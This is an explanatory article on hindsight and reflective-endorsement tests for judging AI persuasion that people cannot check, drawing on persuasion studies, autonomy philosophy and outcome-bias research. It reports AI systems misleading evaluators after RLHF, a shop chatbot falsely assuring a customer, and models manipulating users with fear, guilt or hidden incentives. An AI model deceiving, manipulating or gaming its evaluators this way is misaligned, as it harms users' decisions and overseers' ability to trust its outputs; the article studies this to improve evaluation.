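# Hindsight and reflective endorsement as tests of AI persuasion that a person could not check

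## What the tests are and why they exist

Hindsight tests and reflective-endorsement tests are methods for judging whether an AI system influenced a person acceptably. They address uncheckable persuasion, in which an AI changes someone's mind with a claim or argument that the person cannot yet evaluate for lack of information, skill or time. The tester waits until the person knows more, then asks whether they still stand by the change. By then, the person may have seen how things turned out, an expert's account of what the AI did, or the opposing case.

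Suppose a patient with a chronic illness and no statistical training asks an AI system whether to switch from her established treatment to a newer one. At first, her confidence that the newer treatment is better for her is 30 out of 100. The AI replies with a reanalysis of several clinical trials that adjusts for dropouts and for differences between the trial populations. She cannot follow it, but it seems thorough to her. Her confidence rises to 80, she switches treatments, and she gives the conversation the highest possible rating.

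The 50-point change does not show whether the influence was acceptable. A sound analysis or an invented one could have moved her that far, because she could not tell them apart. Her rating does not show it either. An immediate rating, which a person gives right after the exchange and before learning anything further, rests largely on beliefs the AI has just supplied. If the analysis was wrong, her satisfaction rests largely on mistaken beliefs.

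Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how far this goes, using questions with known answers. Undergraduates answered 30 reasoning problems and then discussed five of them with an advisor, OpenAI's model GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for an assigned answer. On the first four problems, the advisor argued for the correct answer always, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. On the fifth, which the student felt unsure about, it always argued against the student's own answer. When students received no feedback on their answers, the advisor that had always been right persuaded them 90 per cent of the time and the one that had always been wrong 89 per cent. Their confidence moved by 46 and 45 points respectively. In a companion experiment, students saw the correct answer after each conversation.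 There, the advisor that had always been right persuaded them 95 per cent of the time and the one that had always been wrong 61 per cent, and their confidence moved by 48 and 19 points.

Those two experiments ran at different times, but a third assigned feedback at random and found the same pattern. It also used a harder final question, which the student had answered correctly with high confidence.

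Even without feedback, students in the second experiment noticed that the always-wrong advisor erred more often, though this did not make them any less likely to believe it on the final question. In the third experiment's conversations without feedback, true answers persuaded students 81 per cent of the time and false ones 48 per cent, over four early questions on which they had started out confident. People seem able to screen claims to some extent on subjects they know, but the patient does not know the subject.

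### Hidden facts and reasoning beyond the person

She might be unable to check for one of two reasons. The AI may have hidden facts from her by leaving out the unfavourable trials, although she could have drawn the right conclusion from a full list. Or it may have shown her every trial, but the conclusion depends on the statistical adjustment, so she has the facts but cannot follow the reasoning.

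*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives a precise model of hidden facts. A user holds some hypothesis h\*. An unbiased chatbot would show her data from the process that really generates them. A sycophantic one, which favours whatever fits the user's existing view, draws its examples from p(d | h\*), the distribution that would hold if she were right. She does not know this, and she updates by Bayes' rule in the ordinary way:

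p(h | d₁, d₀) ∝ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀)

Here d₀ is what she knew before and d₁ is the new example. Her confidence in her hypothesis grows even though she reasons correctly and has no bias towards her own opinion.

The patient's numbers can come about in this way. Suppose a trial comes out favourable with probability 0.9 if the newer treatment is better and 0.3 if it is not. If she takes two favourable trials as a fair sample, they multiply her odds that the newer treatment is better by nine, from 30:70 to 270:70, which raises her confidence to about 79%. But if the AI picked the two from twenty trials, she should have stayed near 30%, because a favourable pair would almost certainly exist whichever treatment was better and so is almost no evidence.

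Hidden facts are simple to remedy, at least in principle, because someone can tell her about the other eighteen trials and she can redo the sum. If she cannot follow a statistical adjustment, though, telling her what was left out will not help. She has to rely on somebody who can follow it, or wait and see how the treatment works. Many real cases will involve both problems, and a tester who supplies only the missing facts may leave the harder one unsolved.

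### Why immediate ratings reward whatever pleases

The patient's rating also matters because developers train AI systems on judgements like hers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs or choose between pairs of them. The developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements, then adjust the original model so that its outputs earn high predicted scores. Correctness affects this process only through the evaluators' opinion of what is correct. When evaluators cannot tell a good answer from one that merely looks good, training rewards both equally. If answers that merely look good are easier to produce, training can push the model towards them.

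Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks, questions about long passages and programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. After RLHF, approval rose by 14.3 percentage points for programs and by 6.0 or 9.4 points for answers, depending on the reward model, but correctness barely improved. On the passage questions, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with the other. Some programs were only partly correct yet passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators had the material but lacked the time or skill to use it, so this case belongs in the category of reasoning beyond the person. The models were small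 by present standards, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version with hidden facts in *RLHS*. They built a simulated shop in which a chatbot could see the features of three products and the customer could not. They scored the customer's true utility as 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked what the customer needed, and, for buying a suitable product, the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid. As the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while true utility fell below zero, so the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. In one exchange, the trained chatbot assured a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the products qualified, when none did. Another language model played both customer and evaluator during training, so this is more a demonstration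 of the mechanism than a measurement of human shoppers.

Liang and colleagues explain the mechanism by treating an immediate rating as a forecast. The evaluator estimates how well things will go based on her beliefs about the world, which the AI has just influenced. Raising her expectations therefore increases the rating as much as improving her outcome does, and is often easier. Their remedy is hindsight simulation, which shows evaluators a simulated outcome of acting on the advice before they give feedback.

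### How persuasive current systems are

All this matters more because AI systems are good persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared them with expert human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a UK policy stance from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader. A control group discussed a neutral topic with an AI. Across the first two experiments, the AI systems moved attitudes by about 14 points more than the control conversation did. World-championship debaters moved attitudes 6.0 points less than the AI did, and professional fundraisers, in the third experiment, 5.9 points less. The debaters could choose their issues and prepare, and could win £1,000 bonuses. After coaching with a tool that let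 them practise against the AI, they still moved attitudes 4.1 points less than it did.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, while those who had talked to a fundraiser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years gave 7 pence more.

The AI's advantage probably came from making more claims, which also made it harder to check. An unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims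 that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). These associations do not prove that the number of claims caused the persuasion, but people are unlikely to check 37 claims during a 15-minute conversation.

Most of the effect on attitudes fades. Five to ten months later, among the 2,782 people who answered again, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. This fading does little to protect a patient who switches treatment in the first week.

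### The general protocol

A complete test has six steps, here with the patient's numbers.

1. The tester records her starting belief, 30.
2. The AI makes its case.
3. The tester records her belief afterwards, 80, and may also collect an immediate rating.
4. She receives new information. It can be the outcome, real or simulated. It can be a debrief, which is an account of what the AI did and which of its claims were false or misleading. Or it can be a rebuttal, the case against the claim, without a verdict on who is right.
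5. The tester records her later belief. If she has learned the outcome and now judges the AI again, that judgement is a hindsight rating.
6. The tester asks for her endorsement, that is, whether she approves of the belief she holds, of having changed it, or of the way the AI changed it.

Many studies of AI persuasion stop after the third step. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, ran one such study at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in three countries. Its health version is close to the patient's case. Participants chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. They rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after talking to Gemini 3 Pro, which had instructions to favour one. The debrief, which included a video and a compulsory quiz, came after the last measurement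 of belief.

The same study gives a reason for keeping the sixth step separate from the others. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which manipulation does by bypassing a person's reasoning, whatever the result, from outcome harm, which depends on her changing her mind or behaviour in a way that harms her. In the public policy experiments, the model used cues such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to use them, and in 8.8 per cent when given only a goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how many people they influenced, so a tester who knew only the size of the change could not have told which version a participant had used.

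Giving people the missing information can change both their beliefs and their rating of the AI. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 people seek advice from an AI that was pursuing a harmful hidden objective. Some of them used an interface that pointed out manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. Their beliefs shifted 78 per cent less towards the AI's objective than those of participants without the interface, and they judged the AI less ethical, less reliable and less well-intentioned. This is not a hindsight test, because the disclosure came during the persuasion, but it shows how much a favourable rating can depend on what the person has not found out.

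### Retention, and why it is not endorsement

The first, third and fifth steps yield a number, retention, which is the share of the belief change that remains after the new information:

retention = (later belief − starting belief) / (belief after persuasion − starting belief)

For the patient, the denominator is 80 − 30 = 50. If she is still at 80 after the new information, retention is 50/50 = 1. If she has dropped to 55, retention is 25/50 = 0.5, so half of the change remains. If she has dropped to 20, retention is −10/50 = −0.2, and the negative value means she is more sceptical of the newer treatment than she was before the AI said anything.

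Retention is undefined for a person whose belief the AI did not change, and it is unstable when the change was small. For example, a belief that goes from 30 to 32 and then to 35 gives a retention of 2.5. Group averages also hide differences that matter to a doctor. An average retention of 0.5 may mean that every patient gave up half of the change, or that half of them gave up all of it and the rest gave up none.

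Most importantly, retention doesn't measure whether she approves of how she was persuaded. A tester who treated it as approval would get both of the following cases backwards. Suppose a debrief reveals that the AI invented one of its trials, but her doctor then tells her that the genuine evidence still shows the newer treatment is better for her. She stays at 80, so retention is 1. She is glad to have the belief, but she does not endorse the way she came by it. Suppose instead that the AI reported all the evidence fairly, and three months later a large new trial goes against the treatment. She drops to 20, so retention is −0.2. She may still say that she was right to change her mind given what was known at the time, and that she would want the same advice again.

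So the tester has to ask the person, and her answer will depend on what the question is about, how much she knows, and how much she has thought about it. Reflective endorsement is the approval she gives, or would give, after getting enough information and thinking it through. Philosophers disagree about what makes such approval authoritative.

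## What the person is asked to endorse

To judge how much the patient's approval is worth, a tester needs to know whether she approves of her belief, of having changed it, or of the AI's method. A question such as "Do you stand by this?" doesn't distinguish among the three, so the tester can misread even an honest answer.

### The belief, the change and the method

The patient's two cases show that endorsing the belief is different from endorsing the method or the change. In the case where the AI had invented a trial, she kept the belief but rejected the method. In the other, a later trial went against the treatment, and she gave up the belief but still endorsed the change.

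The person may also endorse the AI's method but not the change in her view, or the reverse. Suppose the AI describes one patient who did well on the newer treatment and warns that a single case proves very little. She goes from 30 to 80 anyway. Afterwards she has no complaint about the AI, which told her the truth and cautioned her, but she thinks it was foolish to move so far on an anecdote. Or suppose she has avoided the whole subject for months, and the AI exaggerates the dangers of her illness to scare her into reading about it. She reads the trials carefully and changes her mind because of what they show. She endorses that change but resents that the AI scared her.

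Manipulative tactics are not always associated with larger changes in belief. In the public policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied, appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning other people was associated with more. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons.

A belief is also an odd thing to endorse. If someone believes that the newer treatment is better, asking her straight away whether she endorses that belief nearly repeats the question of whether she believes it. Her answer becomes informative when her confidence and her view of the evidence can differ. For example, after learning that the trial never happened, she might still feel fairly sure about the treatment but admit that she no longer has good grounds for it.

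### Actual and hypothetical endorsement

Actual endorsement is what the person says when asked. Hypothetical endorsement is what she would say if she knew more or had thought for longer. A tester can record actual endorsement, but it may rest on ignorance. Hypothetical endorsement corrects for this, but nobody can observe it, so somebody has to predict it.

Philosophers of autonomy have worked with both, mostly in thinking about desires. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to act on that desire. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes he would act on some other desire, while a willing addict is content to act on his craving. On this view, a person identifies with a desire through her higher-order attitude to it. Frankfurt considered how her attitudes fit together, not where they came from, so a desire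 could pass his test even if somebody had planted both it and her approval of it.

Gerald Dworkin ruled this out by adding a condition he called procedural independence. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), he explained that some influences improve a person's ability to reflect and others subvert it, and that her approval shows autonomy only if nothing has subverted the reflection behind it. This matters for any test of AI persuasion because the AI may have shaped the approval that the tester relies on.

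In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), John Christman asked whether a person who thought critically about how she came to have some value or trait would feel alienated from it, unable to accept it as her own. This test is easier to pass than one that requires her approval, because she need not be glad about how it happened. It is also hypothetical, because few people ever carry out such a review.

Frankfurt's account suggests that a tester should ask the person about the attitude she has now. Dworkin's suggests checking the method of persuasion, and Christman's suggests asking her about the change in her attitude once she knows how it came about.

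Asking a person to endorse a factual belief raises a difficulty that asking her to endorse a desire does not. Whether a newer treatment is better doesn't depend on whether she is content to believe it is. Her endorsement is at most evidence about the treatment, and it is only as good as her understanding of the subject. How an AI may influence her reasoning is much more her own decision, so her informed answer to that question has an authority that an expert on clinical trials could not provide.

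### Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Tarsney (2024) defines a statement as deceptive about a question if it tends to move the listener's beliefs further from those she would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. It is manipulative about a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions.

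Conditions are semi-ideal if someone has shown her all the available relevant information and she has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is. Information counts as available if humanity as a whole has access to it, for instance on the public internet. Tarsney deliberately requires no more than this, so she may still misunderstand what she reads or reason badly. He argues that idealising her further would require contested judgements about what is rational or good, and that preventing deception would then invite paternalism. He also wants conditions that a tester could create or at least approximate.

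Here, a person endorses a belief or action if her better-informed self would judge it appropriate for her in her actual position. This usually matches what her better-informed self would believe or do, but not always. With all the evidence in front of her, the patient might switch treatments at once, yet advise her less informed self to get a second opinion first.

Her change in confidence from 30 to 80 illustrates how the definition applies to beliefs. If she would endorse 70 under semi-ideal conditions, the AI brought her closer, from 40 points away to 10. If she would endorse 50, the AI moved her in the right direction but misled her by overshooting, taking her from 20 points away to 30. The break-even point is 55, halfway between 30 and 80. Tarsney also suggests using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Measured from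 the endorsed belief, this puts the break-even point at about 56. Her case alone would not settle whether the AI's statement was misleading, because the definition concerns what a statement tends to do.

Choices have no such scale, so Tarsney compares options. A statement is manipulative if it tends to make a person choose something that, from the semi-ideal position, she would consider worse for her actual circumstances than what she would otherwise have chosen.

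An advantage of this approach is that nobody has to establish what the AI intended. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that accounts that treat manipulation as a kind of trickery focus on intentions, which is awkward if AI systems have none. Tarsney's definition also covers an AI that misleads with true statements, such as one that cites only two favourable trials out of twenty.

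Other definitions are based on the method of persuasion. In *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), an AI's communication counts as manipulative if it bypasses a person's rational deliberation, gives her a faulty mental state or puts her under pressure, and she responds in a way that benefits the AI as a result. This definition is broad enough to cover some jokes and stories with plot twists. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) likewise treats deception as harmful in itself, because it always bypasses a person's rational decision-making.

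Tarsney objects that an AI might bypass people's deliberation just by being so trustworthy that they believe it. This seems right, and it matters especially when people can't check what the AI tells them. A patient who accepts a sound reanalysis has deliberated about the statistics no more than a patient who accepts an invented one. A rule against bypassing deliberation, read strictly, would forbid an AI from persuading either patient, and would also forbid much of what doctors tell their patients.

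But judging only by the belief the person ends up with also has problems. The invented trial led the patient to a belief about the treatment that she would endorse if she had all the evidence, so by this standard it did not deceive her about the treatment. Tarsney could fairly reply that it deceived her about whether the trial took place. But the verdict then depends on which questions the tester thinks to include, and some of them have to be about the AI's own conduct.

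The definition can also count honest speech as deceptive. Someone deeply attached to a mistaken view might keep it after reading everything available, since semi-ideal conditions do not require her to reason well. An accurate explanation that moved her towards the truth would then move her away from the belief she would endorse under those conditions. This is one drawback of the subjective standard, which Tarsney chose so that developers and regulators would not decide what people ought to believe.

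The standard still involves some contested judgements, because somebody has to decide which information is relevant and in what order to show it to the person. If her answer depends on the order, there may be no single belief that she would endorse.

In principle, testers could compare people's starting beliefs, their beliefs after hearing the AI, and the beliefs they endorse under something close to semi-ideal conditions. This is the six-step protocol with a very demanding fourth step. Tarsney estimates that it would take at least thousands of hours of work for a single model, and developers can cheaply produce many variants of each model. He therefore proposes training other AI systems to detect misleading statements and add the missing context.

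Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had suggested an easier test in *Truthful AI* (2021), in which users ask the AI whether a day of independent research would change their minds. But the user must then rely on the system that influenced her to predict her informed opinion. As Tarsney notes, a capable AI might discourage the question, or answer it misleadingly without telling an outright falsehood.

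### When the person could never follow the argument

Hypothetical endorsement makes good sense when the problem is that facts were hidden from the person. Once someone shows the patient the other eighteen trials, she can be asked directly, and no one has to guess what she would say if informed.

The statistical adjustment is much harder for her to check. Suppose she gets every trial report, the code for the reanalysis and a month to study them. If a month counts as enough time, she is in semi-ideal conditions, but she still cannot tell whether the adjustment is correct. Her judgment of the treatment will still depend on how thorough the documents look or on whom she trusts.

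With five years and a degree in statistics, she could judge for herself. One could read Tarsney's requirement of adequate time as stretching that far, but he wanted conditions that testers could create, and no tester could create these. The resulting judgement would also probably not be hers in any interesting sense. She might weigh the side effects in her own way, but she would reach the same verdict on the adjustment as any competent statistician. A tester could sensibly ask a statistician today instead, but that would be expert review, and calling it the patient's endorsement would wrongly suggest that she had agreed to something.

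It is better to split the question up. The person can say how much she minds side effects compared with a worse illness, and so whether the advice served her aims. She can say whether she wants to rely on a source with this track record. She can also judge the method once someone has described it in terms she understands, such as that the AI invented a trial, or that it accurately reported what most statisticians in the field conclude. Her judgment of the method will be only as good as the description, so someone competent has to write it.

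She cannot say whether the adjustment is correct, so if she answers that question, the tester has measured her trust. When a person cannot follow the reasoning, her endorsement is therefore most useful for judging the method, and the tester needs an expert or an outcome to judge the belief.

### Developers' written standards

Some developers already use such ideas in the documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company uses in training its Claude models, applies reflective endorsement most directly to reliance: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." It is fine for a user to rely on Claude for code if she doesn't want to learn to write it herself, but it may not be if she has said that she wants to improve her own skills.

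The test for deception depends on hypothetical consent, while the test for manipulation doesn't mention what people would endorse. Deception is an attempt to create false beliefs that people have not consented to and "wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening". Manipulation is an attempt to influence people through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Legitimate means include evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant.

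The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 also includes a disclosure test. If Claude would not be comfortable sharing how it is trying to influence someone, or expects the person to be upset to find out, it should treat this as a warning sign of manipulation. This tests the method of influence, and it suits uncheckable persuasion fairly well because the patient could object to an invented trial without understanding any statistics. It would not catch a mistaken analysis that the AI offered in good faith.

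These are all instructions to the model. Nobody asks the person anything, so Claude has to predict during the conversation what she would say on reflection. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, instead barred the assistant from steering users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or other means. This rule restricts the assistant's aims and methods, and it applies regardless of what the user would endorse.

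### What recent studies ask participants

Questionnaires from research on manipulation are a natural place to look for actual endorsement. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and UK seek everyday advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model had a hidden incentive in four of the six conditions. In two of those four, the incentive was harmful, such as making the user more dependent on the model. In the other two, it was prosocial.

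Before and after the conversation, participants rated their belief in a related statement, for instance that overworking can improve life outcomes, and their confidence in that belief, each from 0 to 100. Afterwards, they described in their own words whether their view had shifted and why, and rated the AI on several scales, including how manipulative it was. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points in one direction or the other, and participants who faced a harmful incentive were about twice as likely to shift towards the harmful belief. Finally, the researchers revealed the hidden incentive and asked participants how far they agreed that it was morally wrong. Participants did not rate their belief again after that.

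Akbulut and colleagues also measured behaviour. After the second belief rating, participants in the policy studies could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. Those in the finance studies could ask to see a financial adviser and invest an extra bonus, and those in the health studies could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a few days' supply of a supplement. Participants then rated the model on qualities such as knowledge, objectivity and helpfulness.

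| Question or task | Study | What it captures | Nearest object of endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief or preference, 0–100 | Both | The view held at that moment | The belief |
| Confidence in the belief | Shen and colleagues | How firmly the person holds it | The belief |
| Whether the view shifted, and why | Shen and colleagues | The person's account of the change | The change |
| How manipulative the AI was | Shen and colleagues | A perception of the method, before disclosure | The method |
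| Whether the hidden incentive is wrong | Shen and colleagues | A moral judgement of the aim, after disclosure | None |
| Petition, donation, investment or purchase | Akbulut and colleagues | Willingness to act, sometimes at a cost | The belief |
| Request to see an adviser | Akbulut and colleagues | Willingness to take the matter further | Unclear |
| Knowledge, objectivity, helpfulness | Akbulut and colleagues | An immediate rating of the AI | The method |

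None of these items directly measures whether a participant endorses the belief, the change or the method. Paying for something is better evidence of a firm belief than moving a slider, but a participant may pay because of a claim that she would reject an hour later. Akbulut and colleagues count the request for an adviser as a commitment to the participant's choice, but she might want the adviser to check what the AI told her.

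The rating of perceived manipulation is the closest to a judgement of the method, but a person can find an advertisement manipulative without minding it. Participants also gave this rating before they knew about the incentive.

After the disclosure, when participants were better able to judge, Shen and colleagues asked them whether the incentive was wrong, but this question was about the AI's aim. A participant whose AI was secretly promoting her wellbeing might see nothing wrong with the aim and still object to the secrecy. One more question would have shown how many participants approved of the aim but rejected the method.

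### Wording for the missing questions

A tester could add the missing questions at little cost, once the person has received the new information and given her later belief. For the patient who learned that the AI had invented a trial and whose confidence is now 55, they might read:

- "You now put your confidence at 55. Given everything you have seen, is that higher than it should be, about right, or lower than it should be?"
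- "When you went from 30 to 80, was that a reasonable response to what you knew at the time?"
- "The assistant told you about a trial that never took place. Leaving aside whether its conclusion was right, was this an acceptable way to influence you?"

The question about her belief lets her report that her confidence does not yet match the evidence. The question about the change includes "at the time" because she might otherwise judge her decision by what has happened since. Whether she is glad she changed her mind needs a separate question, since people are sometimes glad of a lucky mistake. The question about the method describes what the AI did and leaves its conclusion aside. In a control group whose AI behaved well, the tester should describe its conduct just as plainly.

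All three need "I cannot judge" as a possible answer, and a follow-up asking whether her answer rests on her own understanding of the argument, the outcome, or somebody else's word. If she cannot follow a statistical adjustment, "I cannot judge" may be the most accurate answer about the belief, and a tester should report it separately from both approval and disapproval.

The same method can also check hypothetical endorsement. Before the disclosure, the tester can ask, "If you learned that the assistant had invented one of its trials, would you still think it had influenced you acceptably?" After the disclosure, the tester asks what the person actually thinks. Comparing the two answers would show how well people predict their own informed judgements. Because the first question may make people suspicious, the tester should ask it only of a separate, randomly chosen group and compare that group's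 predictions with the answers of people who were never asked it.

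## Learning how things turned out

The patient cannot follow the statistical adjustment, but six months after switching treatments she can see whether her illness has improved. That outcome gives her evidence about the advice even if she can't follow the AI's argument. An invented trial can raise her confidence, and it might affect how she feels, because patients who expect a treatment to work often report feeling better on it. It cannot improve her blood tests, so they are a safer measure than her own account of her symptoms.

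An outcome bears mainly on the belief and the choice she based on it, not on the AI's method.

### The option not taken

The patient sees only what happened on the treatment she took. Whether the advice was good also depends on how she would have done on the other one. Suppose 70 per cent of patients like her improve on the established treatment and 60 per cent on the newer one. Of every 100 whom the AI persuades to switch to the newer treatment, 60 will improve and most of those will probably be pleased, although 70 would have improved on the established one. With a more stubborn illness, the rates might be 20 per cent on the established treatment and 30 per cent on the newer one. Switching would then be good advice, even though 70 of every 100 patients who followed it would be disappointed.

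The problem is worse when an AI talks someone out of doing something. A person who turns down a job on its advice never finds out how the job would have gone.

A tester can estimate what would have happened without the AI's advice by randomly choosing which patients receive it and comparing the two groups. The tester can't do this for a single patient, since no one can take both treatments from the same starting point.

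### Luck in one case and in ten

Suppose that sound advice succeeds 80 per cent of the time and unsound advice 40 per cent, since some patients get better whatever they take. Suppose also that before the outcome the advice is as likely to be sound as unsound. If the patient improves, the probability that the advice was sound is

P(sound | success) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.67

One success therefore raises the probability that the advice was good only from 50 to 67 per cent. One failure is more informative, but it still leaves a 25 per cent chance that she received good advice and was unlucky.

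Her regret is weaker evidence than the failure itself, because people sometimes regret choices that went well and accept choices that went badly. If nine in ten patients who do badly regret switching, and one in ten who do well, then 26 per cent of those who got sound advice will regret it, compared with 58 per cent of those who got unsound advice. Her regret then lowers the probability that the advice was sound to 31 per cent, whereas the failure itself would lower it to 25 per cent.

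Many cases together are far more informative. Suppose ten patients followed advice that came from the same method of analysis, so that it was sound for all of them or for none, and eight improved. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable this result is under the two possibilities, is

(0.8 / 0.4)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.6)² = 256 / 9 ≈ 28

If the odds were even at the start, the advice is now about 97 per cent likely to be sound. With seven successes the ratio would be 4.7, and with six it would be 0.8, which is slight evidence that the advice was unsound. Even when most users are satisfied, the result can count against an AI if good advice would have satisfied more of them.

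The calculation assumes that chance affected each patient independently. If ten investors buy the same share on an AI's advice and it rises, that counts as one success, not ten, and the likelihood ratio is 2. The calculation also assumes that the tester counted everyone who took the advice. Counting only those who came back with thanks or complaints could produce almost any success rate.

One person's regret shows that something went wrong for her, or that she thinks so, and is a reason to look at what the AI told her. It is weak evidence of whether the advice was sound. A rate pooled across many people can settle that question if there is a good comparison group, but it cannot show whether the AI treated any particular person fairly. A tester can check a specific complaint without pooling anything, such as when the patient regrets switching because she looked for one of the trials and found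 that it did not exist.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) describes the experiments that made this hindsight bias famous. Students in Israel read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave a probability for each of four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence giving the outcome, which was different for each group.

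In one run of the Gurkha version, students who had read no ending put the probability of a British victory at 33.8 per cent. Those who had read that the British won put it at 57.2 per cent, although the instructions asked them to judge from the information in the passage. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, people who had read an ending rated it more likely than people who had read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

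The ending also changed which facts seemed important. According to one sentence in the account, the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In another run, students who thought the British had won rated that sentence's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 among students who had read no ending and 4.11 among those who thought the Gurkhas had won.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Knowing the ending still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points, not significantly less than in the first experiment. In a third, students who were told the ending guessed the answers of other students who did not know it, and knowing it raised the probability in their guesses by 8.7 points. Fischhoff also describes a study of real predictions, in which people estimated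 the chances of events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Two weeks to six months afterwards, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened.

Replications of the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a successful one from 2021 and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful one had 890 participants and found a medium-sized effect (a standardised difference of 0.60). The failures are a reason not to rely on the exact figure of ten points, but they are weaker evidence against the bias itself, which researchers have also found in other settings, including medical diagnosis and labour disputes.

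Hindsight bias mainly threatens the patient's answer to the question about her change from 30 to 80. If the treatment works, the evidence for it will probably seem to have been clear all along, and she will say yes. If it fails, she may remember the side effects the AI mentioned as an obvious warning and say no, even though the conversation was the same in both cases. She may also misremember her starting point. After a success, she might recall starting at 50 and conclude that the AI barely influenced her. This is one reason to record her beliefs during the test instead of asking for them later.

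Fischhoff acknowledges that revising an estimate after an outcome is not always a mistake. In the example with even odds, the patient's chance of success before she switched was 60 per cent, halfway between 80 and 40. Once she has improved, she should put the next patient's chance at 67 per cent if that patient gets the same advice, because she has learned something about the advice. She would be wrong to think that 67 per cent was the right figure for her own chances when she made the decision.

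### Outcome bias

A person might remember the odds correctly and still judge a decision by its result. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated this bias in five studies with undergraduates. The students read about medical decisions or gambles and how each had turned out, and they understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. Yet when the result was good, they rated the thinking as better and the decision maker as more competent, and were more willing to let that person decide for them.

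In one case, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to +30, students rated the same decision at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing.

The first of the five studies had only 20 participants. They rated 15 medical decisions, some of which differed only in whether the treatment succeeded, so they could have noticed that they were rating the same decision differently. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* replicated that study in 2023 with 692 people, none of whom saw both versions of a decision, and again found higher ratings after successes.

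Outcome bias could distort all three kinds of endorsement, but it most distorts judgements of the AI's method, to which the outcome is least relevant. Suppose an AI uses the same frightening exaggeration on every patient, and 85 per cent of those who do well call this acceptable, compared with 45 per cent of those who do badly. If the advice succeeds 80 per cent of the time, 77 per cent of patients will approve of the method, but if it succeeds 40 per cent of the time, only 61 per cent will. A reader could wrongly conclude from the 16-point difference that one group of patients had met a more honest AI, although the AI treated both groups the same way.

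Baron and Hershey's students judged other people's decisions, so the bias may be larger or smaller when people judge an AI that persuaded them. More importantly, the students already had all the relevant information, so the outcome was no further evidence about the quality of the decision. But the patient does not know whether the reanalysis was sound, and a good result is some evidence that it was. She is entitled to think better of the advice after a success, by about as much as the move from 50 to 67 per cent in the example. She is biased only if she goes further, or if she excuses a method because of the result when she would otherwise reject it.

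### Can better wording help?

Telling people to ignore the outcome seems to do little to reduce hindsight bias. Fischhoff gave his students that instruction in his second experiment, and the effect barely shrank. Warning people about the bias does not help much either. Adding "at the time" to a question makes its meaning clear, but people may still be unable to answer it accurately.

Stating the odds might help people who have forgotten them, but it would not remove outcome bias. The students who judged the gambler showed that bias even though they knew he had an 80 per cent chance of winning.

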